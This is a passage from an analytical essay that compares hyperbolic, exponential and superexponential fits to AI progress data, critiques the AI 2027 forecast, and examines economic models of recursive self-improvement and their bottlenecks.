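Each increase of 1 in q delays the date by about half a year. If that continued, the horizon would become infinite in about 2046 at the best-fitting value of 40. The first three dates have passed. The third was two days after von Foerster's date for an infinite population. Horizons were still finite in METR's November results, published five days after that third date.

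The correction also contains a mistake. In an aside, its author treats a larger q as a sign of stronger feedback, so that q = 2 would mean that dH/dt is proportional to H³. In fact, H³ gives q = ½ and q = 2 requires H^1.5, so a larger q means weaker feedback. This reverses the interpretation of the fits but doesn't affect the comparison of errors.

He also tried a double exponential, which looked almost the same as the exponential, and an S-curve, which had a lower total error but two more constants to adjust. The three curves imply very different futures. He recommended the exponential for short-term forecasts and great caution about longer ones.

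### A Tuesday in 2034

In February 2026, Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fitted hyperbolas to five series and produced a countdown accurate to the millisecond. The post is half a joke ("I am aware this is unhinged"), but it includes a sensible test. He fitted

y = k/(t* − t) + c

to each series and checked which value of t* worked best. When t* is very far away, the curve is nearly a straight line. If a series fits better and better as t* moves into the distance, the hyperbola adds nothing, and any date the forecaster reports is simply the last one he tried.

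Four of the series had no best date: scores on a benchmark of general knowledge, the amount of text a dollar buys from a language model, the time between major releases, and the share of code that AI writes. Only the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI gave a finite date, in 2034. Pedersen concludes that machines are improving steadily while people's excitement about them accelerates. He later corrected three benchmark scores after a reader pointed out errors, but the date did not change because the benchmark series had never influenced it.

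Pedersen's test can rule out a hyperbola in favour of a straight line, but it can't distinguish a hyperbola from an exponential. Take a quantity that doubles every year and equals 1, 4 and 16 in years 0, 2 and 4. His formula fits all three points exactly and puts t* at 5.3 years, although the quantity never becomes infinite. The number of papers may therefore have been growing exponentially.

His other four results are also weak evidence of steady progress. Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so they have to level off. He took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. The series on AI-written code had only two points, which any curve of this type fits perfectly. Pedersen mentions most of these problems himself and says the date really marks when his trend must break.

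### The superexponential curve in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a more serious attempt in 2025 with AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within about two years. No author's median forecast was 2027, but they considered it a plausible year. They supported the scenario with a forecast of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

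One of their two methods extrapolated METR's 80% horizon. It started from 15 minutes in 2025, with a doubling time of four and a half months. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and 40% to a "superexponential" version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on, which add up to

4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months

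The forecast's horizon becomes infinite less than four years after the start. The curve is a hyperbola with q of about 6.6 and r of about 1.15, although the forecast did not include an equation.

The length of task that the forecasters required made surprisingly little difference on this curve. Nikola Jurkovic thought a horizon of a month and a half would be enough for a superhuman coder, while Eli Lifland required ten years. Leaving out any help that AI gives to research, the curves reach these levels as follows:

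| Horizon required | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 working years | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | never | 45 months |

Raising the requirement eightyfold delays the exponential by more than two years but the superexponential by only eight months.

In a critique of the forecast, a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym pointed out that on this curve, a starting horizon of a nanosecond would also become infinite after 45 months. When someone reran the forecasters' simulation with 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, a starting horizon sixty billion times shorter, the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. This is a strong objection because a forecast of future ability should depend heavily on present ability.

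The forecasters expected each doubling to get easier, mainly because they thought longer tasks add fewer new skills. They suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be only half as hard as going from one hour to one week. The physicist doubted this because people can often do a week's work by following tutorials, but a year-long project takes experience. AI also has fewer examples of long projects to learn from, he argued. Neither side had measurements of how difficulty rises over such lengths.

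He also fitted two superexponential curves, each with three constants, to METR's data, and they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a horizon of a few months.

Lifland read the critique before publication and accepted parts of it. He agreed to remove an argument about shrinking delays between training and release. He also confirmed that a widely shared graph of the forecast had not come from the model. After plotting real simulations beside the graph, he agreed that it was unrepresentative. Before the critique appeared, the forecasters had prepared an update that allowed for uncertainty about the 10% figure. The update moved Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder to 2030 under his preferred method.

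That method was the forecasters' main defence, because it relied less on the shape of the horizon curve. It started with the date at which AI would match the best human score on a set of research problems, then added time for the remaining gaps in ability. The write-up showed an S-curve fitted to past scores, but the physicist found that the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates of the date. Lifland replied that the curve had informed those estimates, and promised to make this clearer. The defence only partly succeeds, because the method reduces the influence of one doubtful curve but relies more on personal judgement, which is hard to test against data.

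The assumption about doublings remained important in the group's December 2025 model. One reader who tried the model reported that making every doubling equally hard delays the predicted arrival of an automated coder until 2042.

AI 2027's original curve can now be compared with about eighteen months of new data. On that curve, the time horizon's next doubling by late 2026 should take about 2.7 months, or less if AI is speeding up research. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is shorter than the one the forecasters started from but longer than the superexponential curve implies. The comparison is rough, because the 3.6-month figure describes a trend over some earlier period and AI 2027 used 80% horizons. It suggests that AI has advanced very fast, but that doubling times have not shortened steadily in the way that would lead to an infinite horizon in 2028 or 2029.

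### One kind of progress on two scales

The main alternative to METR's measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Epoch estimates that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch puts the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The index has therefore risen roughly in a straight line since it sped up in 2024.

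A straight line and METR's exponential can describe the same progress. In METR's formula, the chance of success depends on log h − log t. The first term works as a score for the model's ability and the second as a score for the task's difficulty. If ability rises by the same amount every year, log h follows a straight line and h grows exponentially. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that METR and Epoch both use versions of item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates ability and difficulty together. METR converts ability into hours of human work. Epoch doesn't make this conversion, so it can combine very different benchmarks, but a point on its scale is hard to interpret.

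Ord gives chess as an example of the same ambiguity. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating system, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. He shows that taking logarithms can make superexponential growth look slower than exponential but can't remove a finite-time singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. If METR's horizon were close to a singularity, an index that rose with its logarithm should be bending upwards too. Epoch's straight line is therefore some evidence against a near-term singularity, though a hyperbola far from its singularity would also look straight.

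Even the relationship between task length and difficulty is uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of length adds the same difficulty. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal steps on METR's graph needn't represent equal amounts of progress, though Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

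The relation between a task's length and its difficulty helps to explain what the AI 2027 forecasters were assuming. If ability rises steadily and each doubling of task length adds 10% less difficulty than the one before, all future doublings together add only ten times as much difficulty as the next one. If every doubling instead added as much difficulty as the first, ten doublings would lead from a 15-minute task to one of about six working weeks. With the 10% reductions, a task of unlimited length would be no harder than that six-week task. Nguyen and Fithian found a range in which extra length adds little difficulty, but it ends at 30 minutes, and METR had too few long tasks to show whether there is another such range beyond a day.

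### What an infinite time horizon would mean

Ord argues that a time horizon could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. He compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. When a machine stops failing, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, but its reliability has only reached 100%.

Suppose that an AI system makes fatal mistakes at random, at a rate of ten for every 100 hours of human work in its tasks, and that this number falls by one every month. The 50% horizon is then 69 hours divided by the number of mistakes per 100 hours:

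| Month | Fatal mistakes per 100 hours | Success on one-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90.5% | 7 hours |
| 5 | 5 | 95.1% | 14 hours |
| 9 | 1 | 99.0% | 69 hours |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 693 hours |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | infinite |

The last column is an exact hyperbola with q = 1, but the second column falls to zero in a straight line, so nothing in the system speeds up. Ord calls the infinity in the last column a coordinate singularity, a physics term for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure and disappears with a different one.

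Real systems may never stop making mistakes, and they don't necessarily fail at METR's tasks in this simple way. But the example shows that even a good hyperbolic fit to METR's data would not be enough to predict a technological singularity. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability, at any length, on the kinds of task that METR uses. Ord points out that such a system could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that another system might solve much harder problems with less computing. AI 2027 had mentioned, without endorsing it, the argument that a superhuman AI ought to have an infinite horizon, but on Ord's account an AI with an infinite horizon would not necessarily be superhuman.

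### Tasks without a checkable answer

METR can score its tasks automatically, but most real work can't be scored that way. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of people so small and unrepresentative, that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. METR agrees with some of this. On repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and AI models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. Horizons would therefore be much shorter if METR based them on the times of staff who already know the job.

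Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) found them similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

If time horizons grow at the same exponential rate on all kinds of tasks, these differences only mean that some abilities arrive later. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is five to seven doublings behind, or about two years at 3.6 months per doubling. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, and Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at about the same pace. Witkin's objections are therefore stronger against using the graph to measure present ability than against the trend itself.

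In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also disputes the trend. Using figures from inside OpenAI and Google in November 2026, he argues that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than METR's graph suggests, and that the gap is widening. The length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, little more than one doubling on METR's trend, and companies may give their systems harder work as the systems improve. But the figures cover the work that would have to speed up if AI were to drive its own progress, and the growth doesn't look hyperbolic.

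METR's November results show a similar contrast. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, says that models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but were weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can train models on coding and mathematics by automatically rewarding correct answers, but this is much harder for tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where a good answer may take months to recognise.

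## Whether AI research can feed its own growth

A curve fitted to past data is better evidence about the future if a known mechanism would produce that curve. The mechanism proposed for AI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. As Scott Alexander suggested, this could restore the feedback that drove growth in Kremer's population model.

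### Good's argument and Solomonoff's sum

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. This goes too far, because progress could still slow down after machines took over all the research if each improvement made the next one harder to find, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

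Good gave no equation, but twenty years later the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff offered a simple calculation, which Ord retells. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. After the first doubling, the AI systems do research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite.

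The sum depends on every interval being able to halve. Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months, because factories need that long to make and install new chips:

| Doublings completed | Month, with no minimum | Month, with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 46.5 | 48 |
| 10 | 47.95 | 63 |
| 20 | about two minutes before month 48 | 93 |
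| Infinitely many | 48 | never |

The two columns are the same until month 45. After that, the second shows ordinary exponential growth, with speed rising sixteenfold a year. This is far faster than the original 41% a year, but it does not lead to a singularity.

Hans Moravec calculated how quickly the intervals between generations of machines must shrink for a singularity to occur. Suppose the first generation takes two years, the second is twice as fast as the first, the third is three times as fast as the first, and so on. Ten generations then take 5.9 years and a million take 29. The total grows slowly but without limit, so there is no singularity. If speed instead rises with the square of the generation number (four times, nine times, sixteen times), infinitely many generations fit into 3.3 years.

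*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) expresses Good's argument as two equations. While human engineers of fixed intelligence I do the work, AI's intelligence A grows exponentially, with dA/dt = kIA. Once A reaches I, AI takes over the engineering and A replaces I, which gives dA/dt = kA², or hyperbolic growth with r = 2. As an illustration, Kendiukhov measures AI by processor speed, doubling every 18 months, and assumes that a brain is 100 times as powerful as the best computer. Under these assumptions, AI matches the brain in ten years and becomes infinitely powerful 2.2 years later.

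The weak point is the constant k, which Kendiukhov calculates from the past growth of computing as if a fixed amount of human effort had produced that growth. But according to Bloom and colleagues, doubling the density of a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

### Deriving r from the returns to research

Most recent models allow for this rising difficulty by starting from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

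dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures the returns to parallel effort. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only 62%, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the percentage growth a given team can achieve falls by 29% each time A doubles.

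With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential. AI changes this by making L depend on A. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power that a company devotes to research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

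dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 when λ is larger than β, that is, when the extra AI researchers speed up the work more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

The next table assumes that λ is 0.7 and that software efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research:

| β | r | Efficiency after 4 years (start = 1) | What happens later |
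|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 23 | Percentage growth keeps falling |
| 0.7 | 1 | 81 | Exponential growth |
| 0.65 | 1.05 | 143 | Infinite after 18 years |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 38,000 | Infinite after 4.6 years |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | already infinite | Infinite after 2.3 years |

β and λ are hard to measure to within 0.2, and an error of that size can change the forecast from a slowdown to an explosion within five years.

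Ord adds that A in this model represents efficiency, not intelligence. The equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, while each AI researcher stays as intelligent as before. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Estimates of the returns

Economists can estimate the ratio λ/β without knowing λ or β separately. If technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, the extra effort must be just enough to offset the growing difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If this ratio is above 1, r is also above 1.

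Bloom's figures imply very different ratios for different kinds of research. Over roughly four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, a ratio of about 5. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to grow by about 5% a year to keep economic productivity growing by 1% or 2%, a ratio between 0.2 and 0.4.

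For AI, Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, meaning that developers need a third as much computing to train a system of given ability. Staff and experimental computing have also roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is 1. But the other estimates of algorithmic progress that they list run from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year:

| Field | λ/β | r if λ = 1 |
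|---|---|---|
| American economy | 0.2–0.4 | below 0 |
| AI algorithms improving 1.5-fold a year | 0.37 | −0.7 |
| AI algorithms, 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.8 |
| AI algorithms, threefold | 1 | 1 |
| AI algorithms, 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 1.1 |
| AI algorithms, tenfold | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Computer chips | about 5 | 1.8 |

The estimate for chips is surprisingly favourable to Solomonoff. His calculation assumes that ideas never get harder to find, which makes r equal to 2. Allowing for an 18-fold rise in effort lowers r only to 1.8. The lower figure assumes that AI could do everything chipmakers do, including building the factories.

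Estimates for AI software fall on both sides of the threshold. They differ partly because the lowest is for small models and the tenfold one includes every stage of development. Researchers also usually infer algorithmic progress from improvements that extra computing doesn't explain, so better training data can count as better algorithms.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied the same question in 2025 for the research organisation Forethought. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Eth and Davidson also found that software progress would not sustain itself through accumulated ideas alone, and that any explosion would require additional feedback, such as AI doing the research.

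### What could hold the loop back

The derivation assumes that AI can do every part of the research. The main objection, which Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out in 2017, is that research, like the wider economy, can have bottlenecks. Suppose researchers spend 90% of a project's time on tasks that AI can take over, and 10% on choosing what to study, which they still have to do themselves. Even if AI does its tasks instantly, the project will go only ten times as fast.

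Computing power may be a harder bottleneck to remove than human labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. More AI researchers would produce more ideas, but they would have to share the same chips to test those ideas. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive.

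Better algorithms may also need larger computers before they are of much use. In the appendix to their paper, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is the system's ability, A is the quality of its algorithms and T is the computing used to train it. If A and T are both 10, C is 100. If AI researchers then raise A to 1,000 while T stays at 10, C is still 100. Evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones suggests the real relationship lies between this case and one in which algorithms help equally at every scale.

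AI could speed up only the parts of its own development that are easy to check. If two processes each use half of the computing needed for training, eliminating the computing used by one makes training only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI hasn't sped up uses most of the computing. The acceleration could also be confined to coding, mathematics and similar work, with little effect on the wider economy.

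There are good replies to the bottleneck argument, though none removes it completely. Even if bottlenecks limit the speedup to tenfold, ten years of progress could still happen in one. The limit also rises as AI learns the remaining tasks, and a limit due to human labour disappears once AI can do them all. Aghion and his co-authors derived conditions under which automation leads to explosive growth. More capable AI also earns more money to buy chips, which eases the limit on computing. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out the general case in 2026 and found that several loops can sustain acceleration together even if each is too weak to do so alone. But loops that involve factories and power stations are slower than those confined to software.

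### Why each trip round the loop takes time

Ord's main criticism applies even if λ is larger than β and nothing runs short. The growth equation assumes that every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, AI developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time each loop takes the "generation time".

The hyperbola with r = 2 and k = 0.1 starts at 1 and reaches infinity in year 10. If improvements take effect only once a year, each new value is A + 0.1A², where A is the previous year's value. A is then only 6.1 in year 10, 20 in year 12, 398 in year 14, 26 million in year 16 and 70 trillion in year 17. This growth is far faster than exponential, but A is finite at every date, as in Bellina and colleagues' stepwise model.

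For A to become infinite in finite time, infinitely many steps have to fit into that time. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth step and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. Ord proves that a singularity occurs if, and only if, both of these hold:

- the step lengths T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total;
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth step takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and the next value has more than 600 digits. There is still no singularity, because the total length of the steps is infinite. If the nth step instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A, then A becomes infinite after about 100.6 years, although it is only about 415 at year 99.

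The second example also shows that the requirement is unrealistic, since by year 99 each step would have to take less than 10^−180 years. Some loops in AI development can take only seconds, such as a system rewriting the software that manages its own work. But Ord expects such narrow improvements to run out quickly unless the underlying model improves too. Better training methods take months to produce gains, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

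A shrinking doubling time is therefore not enough for a singularity. In the yearly example, the doubling time falls towards zero, but each generation still takes a year. AI 2027's superexponential curve could reach infinity only if the steps behind it also kept getting shorter.

If there is a minimum generation time, later growth depends on how much each step adds. A fixed amount per step leads to linear growth, and a fixed percentage leads to exponential growth, as in Solomonoff's sum with the three-month minimum. Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible. He describes a possible sequence that begins with exponential growth at the pace of human research. The growth rate then rises while AI shortens the steps, settles at a much faster exponential rate, and falls as the systems approach some limit. A hyperbola fitted to the period when the growth rate was rising would match the data well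 but give a date for a singularity that would not happen.

This makes a literal infinity less likely, but it doesn't make rapid progress any safer. In the example with yearly steps, the growth equation wrongly predicts an infinity and its timing is several years too early, but it correctly predicts that A will soon be enormous.

### An epidemic of improvements

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating improvements like infections. Epidemiologists use a reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. Burtsev's version divides the boost that an improvement gives to later research by the rate at which research gets harder. If capability is the logarithm of A in Jones's equation, this number is λ/β. The effect of a small improvement grows from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above 1, and fades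 if it is below 1.

Burtsev's model includes a delay before an improvement starts to help. If the reproduction number is 2 and the delay is six months, the effect of an improvement can double at most once every six months, however much research the company does. More money and staff speed up AI progress without changing the reproduction number. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of a self-amplifying loop, and a loop that has only just passed the threshold may look like ordinary growth for a while.

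The model also shows how such a loop could end. Suppose capability runs from 0 to a frontier at 1, the boost from each improvement stays constant, and difficulty is inversely proportional to the remaining distance to the frontier. If the reproduction number starts at 2, it falls to 1 halfway to the frontier, after which improvements fade. A scientific breakthrough could move the frontier and restart the loop.

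Measuring one company at a time can miss the feedback loop. Two similar companies might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 for their own improvements. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs, the number for the pair is 1.1. Progress would then feed on itself across the industry, even though neither company could sustain it alone.

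### Can anyone test for a blow-up in advance?

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, are more optimistic about measurement. Their central result is that capability becomes infinite in finite time if it always grows at least as fast as the growth equation gives and the returns exponent p is above 1. This cannot happen if capability grows no faster than the equation gives, p is at most 1, and the rate constant a stays bounded. They propose that companies estimate p from their own records by comparing how fast capability rises with how high it already is. They would treat an estimate reliably above 1 as a warning, and an estimate of at most 1 as a certificate of safety if physical limits also hold.

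Ord's criticism of the growth equation applies directly to Jafari and colleagues. Like Ord, they begin with separate updates, but they obtain their continuous equation by letting the time between updates shrink to zero. This assumes the condition he thinks real AI development is least likely to meet.

Their test also covers too little of the curve, since records stop at the level AI has already reached. An exponent of 1.2 today could drop to 0.9 once the easy improvements run out, or an exponent of 0.9 could rise after a breakthrough. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence that an explosion will happen.

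The value of p also depends on the choice of scale, although Jafari and colleagues claim that it stays the same if someone rescales the benchmark losses from which they calculate capability. A quantity that grows exponentially has p = 1, but its logarithm grows linearly and has p = 0. A company could therefore move its estimate closer to the safe range just by changing how it reports its scores.

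They also calculate limits from electricity, cooling and the speed at which chips can move data. These limits restrict a, the pace of growth, but not p. Halving a from 0.1 to 0.05 in the running example only delays infinity from year 10 to year 20. Their proof that physical limits rule out a singularity works only if the feedback from capability is roughly proportional or weaker, so it doesn't cover stronger feedback, the case that worries people most. They recommend power limits and compulsory tests before each new training run, which could still delay a singularity.

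Measurement is still useful despite Ord's argument. Knowing whether the loop is accelerating now, and how much shorter its steps can get, would be enough to plan for the next few years, even without knowing how AI would behave at unlimited levels of ability.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer the first of those questions by asking whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

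From past models, they estimate that raising the index by one point without extra computing takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. If λ/β is 1, keeping up the pace then requires about 15% more research effort. The loop can therefore sustain acceleration only if AI that scores one point higher adds more than 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research over 15% more productive.

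Nobody has directly measured how much each additional point raises engineers' productivity, so the figure here is a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

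The conclusion is sensitive to the assumptions, as some simple variations on the calculation show:

| Assumption | Gain in research effort per point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 9% | 15% |
| Engineers are twice as productive, not four times | 4% | 15% |
| Labour accounts for only a third of research effort | 3% | 15% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 17% | 15% |
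| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 9% | 7% |

The second and third rows are probably closer to the truth than the first. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. In one study, salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models, so faster engineers would speed up only part of the work. But the fourth row matters too, because AI has probably become useful to researchers quite suddenly, and an average over 16 points can hide a feedback loop that has recently become much stronger.

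At 9% per point, the software loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. By the paper's formula, spending on training chips could provide the rest if each point on the index raised a company's budget by about 6%. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year while the index rose about 14 points a year, so revenue grew by nearly 8% per point. But much of that revenue came from new customers paying for abilities that already existed, and revenue cannot keep tripling once AI makes up a large part of the economy.

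The developers' own figures show a rapid increase in the use of AI for research. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI says that the share of its research computing used to run coding systems grew 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. Both figures measure activity, and a company can write far more code or run far more AI systems without making discoveries any faster.

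One of Anthropic's comparisons comes closer to assessing research judgement. It measured how often Claude made better decisions than human researchers about what to do next in an AI project. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. That is a real improvement, but choosing a good next step is easier than deciding which project is worth a year's work.

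Naam reads the companies' internal figures more sceptically. A strong feedback loop should make progress fastest in the work that feeds back into AI, but he finds that this work lags behind METR's trend. The models also did poorly at designing AI tests for METR. Both findings are consistent with a loop that speeds up coding a great deal but the choice of research directions much less, which is the kind of bottleneck that Aghion and his co-authors described.

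Forecasters disagree about how soon this could change. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of prediction, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because a system could build its successor unaided and still take as long as people do.

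AI companies already hold much of the information that would narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Ord suggests governments might require them to report their generation times. If those times stopped falling while each new model brought a similar percentage gain, growth would be settling into an exponential, though possibly one much faster than today's.
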